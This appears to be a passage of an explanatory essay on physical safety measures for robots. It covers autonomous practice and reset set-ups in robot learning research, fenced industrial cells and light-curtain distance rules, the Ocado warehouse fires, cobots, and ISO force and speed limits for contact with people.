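The next task was to hang an oven mitt on a hook, which a camera could check reliably by looking for the right colour at the hook. But the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt had lain untouched for some hours. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that constant handling gradually bent the mitt out of shape. These changes made it impossible to compare policies fairly, so they switched to rigid objects: a roll of tape that goes on a hook and a plastic nut that goes on a peg.

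The mitt had also reached an irrecoverable state about once in 100 attempts, when it got caught under the hook or fell outside the workspace. The researchers tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. A tether like this also limits how far an object can go, though the string can snag or tangle.

The hook and the peg also helped with the reset. Because they were fixed in place, the robot could take a successfully hung object off again by replaying a recorded movement. The drawback is that the robot practised with a hook that never moved.

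Only a small part of this retreat from laundry concerned irrecoverable states. Resets contributed to the first step, from laundry to a sock, but so did the number of demonstrations required. The mitt then replaced the sock because success was hard to recognise, and rigid objects replaced the mitt because cloth changes shape. The string solved the problem of lost mitts. Mirchandani and colleagues also warn that if a reset fails even 1% of the time, somebody has to watch the robot, which removes much of the point of letting it practise alone.

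### How much the robot's own practice helped

The researchers then measured the value of autonomous practice on tasks where they had already solved these problems. They used the tape, the nut and five simulated tasks, and reported more than 10,000 real-world evaluations and over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. The table gives success rates, with the number of human demonstrations in brackets.

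| Task | Fewer demonstrations | With some autonomous successes added | With more autonomous successes added | More demonstrations instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on hook (real) | 44% (20) | 55% | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Nut on peg (real) | 44% (50) | 58% | 64% | 53% (100) |
| Square nut on peg (simulated) | 15.5% (10) | 22% | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
| Soup can in basket (simulated) | 16.5% (2) | 33.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
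| Book in caddy (simulated) | 40.5% (2) | 30.5% | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
| Stacked bowls (simulated) | 50.5% (2) | 59.5% | 54% | 83% (5) |
| Mug on plate (simulated) | 58% (2) | 80% | 82.5% | 79% (5) |

The smaller set of autonomous successes added an average of 10 percentage points across the seven tasks, and the larger set added about the same. Extra demonstrations added 25 points. Four of the simulated tasks used only three extra demonstrations, compared with 50 or 100 autonomous successes.

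The exceptions are the real nut, where the larger autonomous set did better than doubling the demonstrations, and the mug, where the two were roughly equal. The 11-point gap for the nut could be chance, with 100 trials for each policy.

The resets and the tests of success worked, so the physical set-up does not explain these modest gains. A more likely cause is that the researchers kept only successful attempts, most of which started from situations the policy could already handle. To test this, they collected new data from starting positions close to ones where the robot had failed. Human demonstrations from these positions helped more than the same number from random positions, but the robot's own successes from them helped no more than its successes from anywhere else.

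Practice improved the robot's performance more when it was more varied. The researchers trained a tape policy on 50 demonstrations, then added 50 of the robot's own successes from outside the usual starting area. The success rate from normal positions rose from 80% to 90%. In another test, they added 50 successes with a different roll of tape, and the success rate with that roll rose from 27% to 51%. The set-up may therefore have indirectly reduced the gains by limiting variety, since it had only one hook and one roll of tape.

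QT-Opt shows that more autonomous practice can improve a policy. About 28,000 further grasps, collected while the policy was still learning, raised its success rate on new objects from 87% to 96%. Those robots learned from failures as well as successes and practised on many varied objects. Mirchandani and colleagues also tried a method that learns from failures, but it did no better than copying the successes. They suggest they may have had too little data for it.

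### When the place of use has no rim

On the sloped table in the previous section, a robot can push an object hard to the right and the slope will return it to 85 cm. A policy trained there may learn to use this to place objects at 85 cm. On a bare table, two such pushes from 85 cm would send the object to the floor. Training would not have discouraged these pushes, because objects could not fall off the sloped table.

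Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, make the same objection to isolated training cells. A cell without people does not prepare a robot to work around them, and the difference can lead to unexpected and possibly dangerous behaviour. They instead put the robot in its real surroundings but start with weak motor commands. Software measures how often the robot does something unsafe and sets the torque limit so that this rate multiplied by the limit stays below a fixed bound. The limit therefore rises as the robot makes fewer mistakes. A designer could use a similar rule to lower a rim in steps as the robot pushes fewer objects against it.

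A protected workspace can also give the robot too little variety. Zhang and Weihs point out that every reset is a chance to put the robot in an unfamiliar room, and a robot that never needs resetting misses those chances. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a possible example of this problem. Policies that learned without resets, from simple measurements instead of camera images, scored well during training but very poorly in later tests. Without resets, a robot may spend most of its time in a few arrangements it already handles, while a test can start it anywhere.

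How much this mismatch matters depends on where the robot will work. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained and tested their robots on picking objects out of a bin. A factory can likewise avoid a mismatch by keeping the bin its robot trained with. In a home, nobody is likely to put a rim around every table. A robot trained behind a rim would still have learned a good deal about grasping, and might need only a short period of supervised practice at an open edge, but somebody would have to plan for that practice.

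### Pretraining and automatic resets

Specially designed workspaces would matter less if robots needed fewer attempts or could restore the scene themselves. Broad pretraining, in which a model learns from large and varied data before training on the task, could reduce the number of attempts. If a robot lost one object per 100 attempts, someone would have had to fetch an object 5,800 times during QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps, compared with twice for a pretrained robot that needed 200 attempts.

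Mirchandani and colleagues trained all their policies from scratch and left the effect of pretraining to future work. Pretraining alone doesn't keep objects within reach. In the 2026 simulations by Wu, Fang and colleagues, arms controlled by large pretrained models gradually spread their objects out of reach.

In *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, a network that takes in both pictures and text, looks at the scene and proposes a task together with a plan for resetting the scene afterwards. The reset undoes the task's steps in reverse order. If the robot pushes a yellow block into a marked area and then stacks a red block, it resets the scene by first putting the red block back on the table and then pushing the yellow one out. A second network carries out each step by adapting one of a few human demonstrations. If the task succeeds but the reset fails, the system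 keeps the record of the successful part and treats the disturbed scene as the start of a new task.

That last rule is a sensible way to avoid calling for help as long as everything is still within reach. It doesn't help when an apple is on the floor, out of reach, and a reverse plan can't restore a broken glass.

The evidence that the resets work is also limited. RADAR succeeded in 81 of 100 attempts across ten simulated tasks, but the simulator restored the scene after each attempt, so this figure measures only how often RADAR did the task. Wang and colleagues showed examples on a real arm, such as folding a towel, but did not measure how often the resets worked. They call fully reliable resetting an open challenge, because the chance of completing a cycle is roughly the chance of doing the task multiplied by the chance of undoing it. If both chances were 81%, about one cycle in three would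 fail.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test on real robots in *ENPIRE*, using coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. With feedback from people, the agents first wrote a reset routine, a test of success and a set of limits on the robot's movement for each task. If the robot broke a limit, the attempt ended as a failure and the reset began. The agents then worked on improving the policy without human help, and could not change these routines.

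The agents used up to eight two-armed robots to develop policies that reached 99% success on bench tasks such as sliding a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. This figure allows up to eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on half of them would reach the same figure. Xiao and colleagues reply that the tries are not independent, since the robot has seen its earlier failures, and that recovering from a failure is part of the skill. That is fair, but a robot can retry only if the failure leaves the object within reach.

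When the agents had to solve the T-block task by writing rules, without training a network, all three succeeded in simulation but only one succeeded on the real robot. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, which their makers have since replaced with stronger models, so newer agents may do better.

ENPIRE still needs a special set-up, but it reduces the work involved. People assess the reset once per task, and every robot in the fleet can then use it. The agents can also vary the starting positions automatically, which helps with the lack of variety. For inserting a computer card, they used a much wider range of positions than earlier work. But the robots still worked at prepared stations and within fixed limits, and for the more delicate tasks the reset placed them at the start of the hardest step. *Physical AI*, an October survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), still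 lists human effort for supervision or resets among the usual demands of real-world practice.

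## Fences, mechanical stops and grids in factories and warehouses

Factory barriers usually keep people away from a robot, rather than keeping objects close to it as a rim or bowl does. If people can't get past the fence and the arm can't reach beyond it, a bad program cannot make the arm hit or crush anyone outside.

The main international standard for such set-ups, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics*, covers the robot as its maker supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished *cell*, which is the robot with its tools, conveyors, fences and gates.

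### How a fenced cell works

Axelent's *Robot safety*, a guide from a company that makes machine fences, describes a robot cell as a set of nested spaces. The maximum space is everything the arm could reach without limits. Stops or other limits confine the arm to the restricted space. The operating space, inside the restricted space, is where the arm moves while running its program. The fence surrounds the restricted space, and Axelent places it at least 120 mm away because fingers fit through wire mesh.

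To save floor space, designers often place the fence well inside the arm's maximum space. The cell is then safe only if the limits on the arm's motion hold, because a fence is a poor way to stop a robot. Some manufacturers advertise fences that withstand impacts of 2,000 joules or more, the energy of a 250 kg mass moving at 4 metres per second. Axelent argues that even a fence that survives the impact can swing or bend outwards into the people behind it. Part 2 of the standard forbids using a fence to limit the robot's motion where the robot could deform it dangerously.

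A mechanical stop is a block or pin that a joint runs into. KUKA's *Working Range Limitation A1* (2012), a manual for a small industrial arm, describes extra stops that bolt to the base frame and limit how far the arm can swing round. A stop must absorb all the energy of the moving arm. According to Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops*, the company sizes its stops to do this, and they can halt the robot at its nominal load and speed.

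The force on a mechanical stop can be very large. Suppose an arm 2 metres long has a moment of inertia *I* of 50 kg m² about its base and swings at an angular speed *ω* of 3 radians per second. Its kinetic energy, ½*Iω*², is 225 joules. If the stop is 15 cm from the axis and moves 15 mm while bringing the arm to rest, the average force on it is 225/0.015 = 15,000 newtons, about the weight of one and a half tonnes. The force is greater if the motor is still pushing.

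An impact like this can damage the robot. KUKA tells users to take an arm out of operation after it hits a stop and to consult the company. The stop may prevent an injury but leave the robot unable to work until somebody has inspected it. In the example, the arm also turns another 0.1 radian as the stop gives way, carrying its tip 20 cm further. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for US workplace inspectors, allows for this extra movement by setting the edge of the restricted space at the furthest point the robot can reach after a limiting device acts.

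Part 1 of the standard also covers electro-mechanical and software limits, which are easier to adjust than a steel block but depend on a working circuit.

The fence also needs a gate, because people have to go in to clear jams and make repairs. A switch called an interlock detects when the gate opens and makes the control system stop the robot, usually by cutting the power to its motors. Some gates also have a lock that holds them shut until the robot has stopped.

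| Measure | What it does | Needs a working circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fence | Keeps people out | No |
| Mechanical stop | Blocks a joint at a set angle | No |
| Limit switch | Stops the robot when a joint passes a set angle | Yes |
| Safety-rated software limit | Stops the robot at the edge of a programmed space | Yes |
| Interlocked gate | Stops the robot when somebody opens the gate | Yes |
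| Light curtain or scanner | Stops the robot when it detects a person | Yes |

Engineers grade safety circuits by how rarely they fail dangerously. According to Axelent, the control systems of most industrial robots must reach "performance level d", while small, slow and weak robots need only level b. SICK's interview with a sensor-company engineer, *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), adds that the previous edition of the standard often required level d for everything, while the new one sets the level for each safety function by its risk.

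Level d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level b to less than one per 100,000 hours. At one failure per million hours, a factory with 100 interlocked gates, each in service for 5,000 hours a year, would have a dangerous interlock failure about once every two years. The failure would injure someone only if a person went through the gate before anybody noticed the fault, so the risk is small, but a fence panel has no interlock that can fail.

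### Where to put a light curtain

A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts them. It leaves the way open, so it must detect a person early enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula for the minimum distance *S* between the curtain and the danger:

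*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time from detection until the robot is safe. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand or other body part can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts. *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and worn brakes.

The standard sets *K* at 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm per second for a walking person. If the higher value gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may use the lower one, as long as the distance is still at least 500 mm. A designer who measures *T* has to stop the machine ten times and use the longest time.

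Suppose a robot behaves like a 100 kg mass moving at 2 metres per second, and its brakes exert a steady 500 newtons. Braking takes *mv*/*F* = 100 × 2/500 = 0.4 seconds. If the curtain and control system take another 0.1 seconds to react, *T* is 0.5 seconds. With *K* at 2,000, the distance is 1,000 mm, so the designer may use 1,600 instead, which gives 800 mm. Doubling either the mass or the speed doubles the braking time, which raises *T* to 0.9 seconds and the distance to 1,440 mm.

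The table shows the effect for a robot with a danger zone of 3 by 3 metres and the same kind of boundary on all four sides. It omits *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*, which would make the light-curtain cells even larger.

| Boundary | Distance from the danger zone | Total floor area |
|---|---|---|
| Wire-mesh fence | 120 mm | 10.5 m² |
| Light curtain, original robot | 800 mm | 21.2 m² |
| Light curtain, robot twice as heavy or twice as fast | 1,440 mm | 34.6 m² |

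The light curtain makes it easier to bring in parts, but it doubles the floor area for the original robot and more than triples it for the heavier or faster one. A fence gate can also require more floor area. If it has no lock, it must be far enough from the robot that a person who opens it cannot reach the robot before it stops.

The formula also does not cover running, jumping or falling, which ISO excludes from the standard. Somebody running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres in half a second, much more than the 800 mm in the example. The standard applies only to people aged 14 and over, and it does not cover objects that a machine throws out. A robot that loses its grip on a part while swinging can throw it through a light curtain, whereas a strong enough fence would stop it.

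### When people have to go inside

Fences protect people best during normal production. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened at other times, such as during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. OSHA gives no accident rates, so these findings do not show how much more dangerous an hour inside the fence is than an hour outside.

OSHA's examples show how protection can fail. In one, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to continue, and the robot struck the worker. In another, someone accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

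Barriers can add to the danger. One worker entered a cell during automatic operation, and the back of the robot's arm pinned the worker against a post described in the accident report as a "safety pole". A separate OSHA presentation describes a robot that trapped an employee against a guardrail.

OSHA requires a slow manual mode for programming inside the fence, in which no part of the robot moves faster than 250 mm per second. At that speed the robot has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 metres per second, but each movement takes eight times as long. The programmer also holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might.

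For most repairs, workers should disconnect the power and lock the switch so nobody else can turn it back on. While the lock is in place, no command can drive the motors, but an arm can still drop under its own weight when hydraulic pressure leaks away, and springs and pressurised cylinders can still move parts. Workers must also remember to apply the lock, and OSHA lists pressure to restart production among the causes of missed steps.

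### Reach, layout and lost time

Mechanical stops reduce the floor area a robot can reach. If stops reduce the rotation of its base from 340 degrees to 120, the robot loses 65% of that area. The fence can then enclose a smaller area, which frees some floor space. But if a new product needs the missing angles, somebody has to move the stops and probably the fence, and assess the risks again.

Light curtains and scanners make layouts more flexible but can cause more stoppages. Axelent recommends low barriers around shared work areas, partly because people who wander in make the robot stop. SICK recommends sensors that slow the robot only when somebody approaches. Both companies sell this kind of equipment, and neither gives measurements of the time saved.

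The working time lost to stops depends heavily on how the robot restarts. Thirty stops of 20 seconds in an eight-hour shift take up ten minutes, or about 2% of the shift. If each stop lasts two minutes because somebody has to check the cell and press a button, the loss is an hour, or 12.5%. OSHA describes a faster alternative in which the motors keep their power while a safety system holds the robot still, and the robot resumes by itself when everyone has left. But keeping the robot still then depends on the control system and the sensors that detect people.

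Some companies avoid fences by using robots that are slow and weak enough to touch people safely. Others close a whole floor to people.

### Warehouse floors without people

A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, so the current formula adds the distance the robot travels before it stops. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It stops after 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres. A person walking towards it covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the robot must detect the person at least 2.97 metres away, even without the other allowances. At half the speed, the required detection distance is 1.46 metres.

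Many warehouses avoid these limits by keeping people off the floor where the robots drive. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, robots carry whole shelves across a fenced floor to workers at its edge. Each robot finds its position by scanning codes on the floor. The robots don't have to recognise pedestrians or predict where they will walk, and they can drive faster than they safely could among people.

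A storage grid simplifies the problem further. Containers of goods stand in stacks with no aisles between them, and robots running on rails above the stacks lift the containers out. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two such grids at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and its designers had not intended people to enter it. More than 500 robots worked there, though a later report by the same authority gives more than 1,000.

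A robot's position on a grid is two whole numbers, a row and a column. The rails steer the robot, and because the containers are standard, it always picks up the same shape in the same way. The main planning problem left is traffic. The rails prevent a robot from entering a corridor but not from hitting another robot on the grid, so software has to make sure that two robots never try to use the same square at the same time.

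These simplifications restrict what the warehouse can do. Anything too large for a container has to go elsewhere, and if a container has five others on top of it, robots must move those five first. The size restriction may matter little for groceries. Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) reports a range of 58,000 items, though not all of Ocado's warehouses used grids. The system also doesn't solve the harder problem of taking single items out of the containers. In 2020 Ocado used robot arms for some of this work but was still developing their vision and grippers.

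Keeping people out also makes it harder to deal with problems inside. A person can walk down an ordinary aisle to pick up a dropped packet, but on a grid, staff have to stop robots before anyone can safely reach a breakdown.

### The fires at Andover and Erith

At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, a robot caught fire while charging at Ocado's Andover warehouse. According to Euronews (2019), the company, its insurer and the local fire service traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charger at the edge of one of the grids. The fault set light to the plastic lid on top of the robot.

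Ocado's camera footage helped Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority reconstruct what followed. The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Staff called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

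By then the fire was deep inside a tightly packed grid that firefighters could not enter. BBC's *Fire sweeps through Ocado's Andover warehouse* reports that 200 firefighters were there at the fire's height. They tried foam, ordinary hoses and a very high-pressure water lance, but none worked. The fire lasted four days, forced nearby residents to leave their homes and destroyed the building.

Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) reported no injuries among its staff or the public, and the BBC reported that four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation. Ocado Group's annual results put the cost of the fire at £111.8 million before insurance, including lost assets. The company also lost about 10% of its sales capacity and a further 10% that it had expected to grow into. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reported that the company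 planned to cut 400 jobs.

Keeping people off the grid ruled out one kind of irrecoverable state, in which a moving robot hits a person. It did not prevent a fire, and the features that made the grid efficient also made the fire hard to fight. The Andover grids had none of the aisles that give firefighters a way in between the racks of a conventional warehouse.

But the design was only part of the cause. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) names the late call and the switched-off sprinklers as contributory factors, and concludes that they made the loss of the building inevitable.

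Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reports that Ocado then removed the plastic lid from its robots, which served no practical purpose, and added smoke detectors. It also planned to put heat sensors in the grids for unchilled goods, which had none. Only the Andover site had used the faulty type of charger. Removing the lid is an example of inherently safe design, and it did not reduce what the robots could do. The detectors only help if they work when a fire starts, and the system at Andover had failed to do so.

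Another fire broke out on 16 July 2021, this time at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gives the cause as a collision between three robots on the grid. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and that nobody was reported injured. The fire was again deep-seated, and about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring it under control.

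The Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. Ocado credits its fire protection, much of which it had added after a safety review in 2019, but that is the company's own assessment, and the earlier fire also differed in other ways. At Erith the sprinklers worked, and the fire started around midday, with hundreds of people in the building. Still, the Erith fire shows the limits of removing one cause at a time. A safer charger could not have prevented a collision between robots, while sprinklers and fire barriers can limit the damage however a fire starts.

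## Limiting a robot's force and speed

A fence is no use when a person and a machine must handle the same part. In 1995 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, studied this problem at a General Motors truck plant, where workers guided dashboards and heating units into vehicles on a moving line. According to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016), the job tired the workers and hurt their backs, but the plant's robots all operated behind fences. Colgate and Peshkin designed a machine that could steer a heavy part but not propel it. A postdoctoral researcher in their laboratory named it the "cobot".

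### Cobots that could steer but not push

*"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) describes the simplest cobot, a single wheel that rolls on a flat surface beneath a handle. No motor drives the wheel forward. A motor steers it, and because the wheel pivots about the point where it touches the surface, steering does not move the handle. A sensor under the handle measures which way the person is pushing.

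In open space, the computer steers the wheel in whatever direction a person pushes, so the handle moves freely, like a chair on castors. At the edge of a forbidden area, the computer holds the wheel parallel to the boundary, so pushing against the boundary makes the handle slide smoothly along it.

The resistance comes from the wheel's sideways grip. *Cobots* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1999) puts the strength of such a boundary at well over 100 pounds of force (about 450 newtons). To match that, a conventional robot would need joint motors strong enough to injure the worker. Brakes on the joints would avoid that danger, but *Cobot Architecture* (Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues, 2001) explains that they tend to make a boundary feel jagged and waste the worker's effort as friction.

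Peshkin and Colgate wrote that no amount of "malevolent steering" by the computer could make the cobot move on its own. Its construction ensures that a stationary cobot on a level floor stays still when nobody pushes it, whatever the computer commands. Steering can't speed up a moving load either, because turning a free-rolling wheel only changes the load's direction.

The machine can still steer the load the wrong way, because the forbidden areas exist only in software. *A new intelligent device*, an article about the same machine, notes that a fault in the motor or controls could cause this. A 50 kg load moving at 1 metre per second carries 25 joules of kinetic energy and could hit a car body or a bystander.

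The drawback of this design was that the person had to supply all the power, so the cobot couldn't do anything when nobody was there to push it. This was acceptable for some jobs. General Motors built a three-wheeled cobot that helped workers take the doors off newly painted cars without scratching them, and a worker could move it with a few pounds of force. Peshkin and Colgate also argued that guidance often helps a worker's body more than power does, since pushing a load forwards mainly uses the legs, while steering it strains the arms and back.

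### Weak motors and balanced arms

Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues describe later cobots that add a little power to the worker's own effort. Colgate told Northwestern Engineering that the team had considered powerful motors but "decided it was too dangerous". Other companies then used the word "cobot" for motorised arms that work beside people, which is now its usual meaning. These arms move by themselves, so their safety depends on limiting their force and speed.

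The simplest physical limit is a weak motor. An ordinary arm can't use one, because its motors have to hold up the arm as well as the load. *Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms* (Johnston, Orekhov and Simaan, 2023) proposes carrying the arm's weight with springs. As a joint turns, a wire wraps around a specially shaped wheel and stretches a spring, whose pull approximately cancels the arm's weight at each angle. The motors then only have to lift the load and move the arm.

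Suppose the moving part of an arm weighs 10 kg, with its centre of mass 0.5 metres from the shoulder and its gripper 1 metre from the shoulder. Holding the arm out horizontally takes 49 newton-metres of torque, and a 3 kg load in the gripper adds another 29. An unbalanced arm therefore needs a motor that can supply 78 newton-metres. If that motor drives the empty gripper down onto somebody's hand, the motor and the arm's weight together press with about 127 newtons. In a balanced arm, the motor has to hold only the load, so it needs just 29 newton-metres and can press with no more than 29 newtons, whatever the software commands.

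The balanced arm is safer and can still lift the same 3 kg, but it is more complex. Johnston and colleagues point out that counterweights, the main alternative to springs, make the robot heavier. They also acknowledge that the approach is limited for industrial jobs that need a high payload or a long reach, because balancing the arm does not reduce the weight of the load.

A weak motor can still cause a hard impact. A push of 29 newtons over half a metre can bring a 15 kg mass to about 1.4 metres per second, so a designer has to limit speed as well as force.

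### Power and force limiting

*Power and force limiting* allows contact between people and robots but keeps its force and pressure below set thresholds. The rules used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but are now in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 2 of the industrial robot standard. The European Union listed the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that European law now presumes that a machine built to this standard meets the safety requirements the standard covers.

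The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, or clamping, the robot traps a body part against something, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't pull away. In *transient* contact, or free impact, the robot knocks a body part that can move out of the way. The standard limits both force and pressure for each kind, and a contact has to stay within both limits. The pressure limit usually matters most for edges and corners. The force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue without putting much pressure on the skin.

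Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the thresholds partly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Because tissue tolerates brief loads better, the rules double the permitted force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead. Pain usually begins well before injury, so these limits are cautious for the people tested, but they do not show what is safe for a child.

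These limits may change. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits in the technical specification preliminary. A later report for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers, says that they came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. It proposes new limits based on impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition kept the old limits. It puts them in an annex labelled "informative", which means they are guidance, while its requirements for the reliability of safety functions are binding.

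### How fast a robot may hit someone

A force limit has to become a speed limit before a robot can use it. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model of a collision, in which two masses meet with a spring between them. The symbols are:

- *m*<sub>R</sub>, the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person feels at the point of contact
- *m*<sub>H</sub>, the effective mass of the body part
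- *k*, the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre of compression
- *F*, the largest force the body part may experience
- *v*, the robot's speed relative to the body part just before contact

When the robot hits, it slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring is most compressed, and the force is greatest, at the moment when both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is *m*<sub>R</sub>*v*/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the robot's original ½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*² leaves the energy that has gone into the spring:

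½*μv*², where *μ* = 1/(1/*m*<sub>R</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>H</sub>)

The quantity *μ*, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

Whether the robot then bounces off or keeps pushing makes no difference to this result, because the peak force has already passed.

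For example, a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an estimated effective mass of 15 kg, because the technical specification adds half the moving mass to the load. The specification treats the chest as a 40 kg mass and the hand as 0.6 kg. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest and 75 for the hand. The example uses a force limit of 140 newtons for clamping, which the gripper maker Robotiq quotes as the specification's suggested maximum. For a free impact, it uses twice that.

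| | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass *μ* in a free impact | 10.9 kg | 0.58 kg |
| Speed limit in a free impact (280 N) | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Reduced mass *μ* when clamped | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Speed limit when clamped (140 N) | 0.23 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

A free hand is stiff but very light, so the robot can knock it aside at a fairly high speed. A hand against a table can't move, which is equivalent to making *m*<sub>H</sub> infinite in the formula. The reduced mass then rises to the full 15 kg, and the speed limit falls by a factor of ten.

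Zanella and colleagues criticise the technical specification because, for clamping, it lowers the permitted force but still assumes that the body part can recoil. With that assumption, the speed limit for a trapped hand in the example would be 0.67 metres per second, five times the limit from the stricter calculation.

Measurement can catch such an error. DGUV tells companies to measure the contacts they expect with a force and pressure gauge that contains a spring as stiff as the body part. The gauge is fixed, so it can't recoil as a free hand would. DGUV adds that trapped hands and forearms usually determine the design of the whole workstation. It wants the layout to keep the robot away from people's heads and to confine any unavoidable clamping to the arms and hands.

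It also requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. An arm that stops when it meets resistance may still pin someone's hand to the table, and cutting the power can lock the arm in that position.

### What the limits cost in output

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool attached. If the system can determine which body part the arm might hit, which way the arm is moving and that nothing can trap the person, the average limit is 2.2 metres per second for a hand, 1.5 for the chest and 0.22 for the face. Without that information, the system has to assume a trapped face and use a cruder estimate of the arm's mass. The limit is then 0.10 metres per second for every body part, about 5% of the average limit for a free hand.

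These speeds are calculated, and their effect on output depends on how much of its time a robot spends moving. Suppose the 15 kg robot from the example carries parts between two points 1 metre apart and takes four seconds to grip and release each part. The table leaves out the time the robot takes to speed up and slow down.

| Situation | Speed | Time per part | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
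| Behind a fence | 2 m/s | 5.0 s | 720 |
| Free impact with the chest possible | 0.54 m/s | 7.7 s | 470 |
| The same, and a hand could be trapped in the last 10 cm of each move | 0.54 m/s, then 0.13 m/s | 8.9 s | 410 |
| A hand could be trapped anywhere along the way | 0.13 m/s | 19 s | 190 |

Force limiting reduces this robot's output by about a third if nothing near its path can trap a hand, and by almost three quarters if a hand could be trapped anywhere. If a hand can be trapped only at the ends of each move, the robot recovers most of the difference, which is a good reason to clear posts and shelves from the path. The loss is also smaller when the robot does slower work. If it spent another 16 seconds driving a screw into each part, the chest limit would reduce its output by only about 11%.

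Having robots work beside people can also save time. Zanella and colleagues cite a 2011 thesis by Julie Shah, which found that teams of people and robots could cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people working alone. This supports collaboration, but a factory choosing between force limiting and a fence needs to compare the same robot doing the same task under both arrangements.

Some companies accept slower robots without using the safety benefit. Taczała (2025), a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, writes in *Changes to ISO 10218* that many factories put their cobots behind barriers anyway. These arms are slower than ordinary industrial robots even with force control switched off. Mitsubishi sells industrial robots, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim follows from the design. A light arm with small motors stays slow even when no one is nearby, whereas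 a speed limit in software can be lifted.

### Robots too weak to need much protection

Part 1 of the 2025 standard introduces a category for very weak robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, list the three conditions for Class I:

- The moving parts weigh 10 kg or less.
- The tool can move at no more than 250 mm per second.
- The arm can exert no more than 50 newtons.

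A robot has to meet the Class I conditions at its maximum capability, without help from safety functions. An arm that could move faster but is limited by software to 250 mm per second belongs in Class II, along with every other robot that doesn't meet the conditions. Class I is therefore the part of the standard that comes closest to safety by construction. In return, the standard allows a Class I robot's safety functions to be less reliable than those of a stronger machine.

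According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 newtons is below the onset of pain everywhere the Mainz researchers tested. That figure is for steady pressing, and an impact can briefly exceed it. By the formula above, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg that hits a trapped hand at 250 mm per second produces a peak of about 150 newtons, which is acceptable for a brief contact with a hand. But Zanella and colleagues' limit for a free impact with a face is 150 mm per second for an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, so a Class I robot of similar mass could exceed it at full speed.

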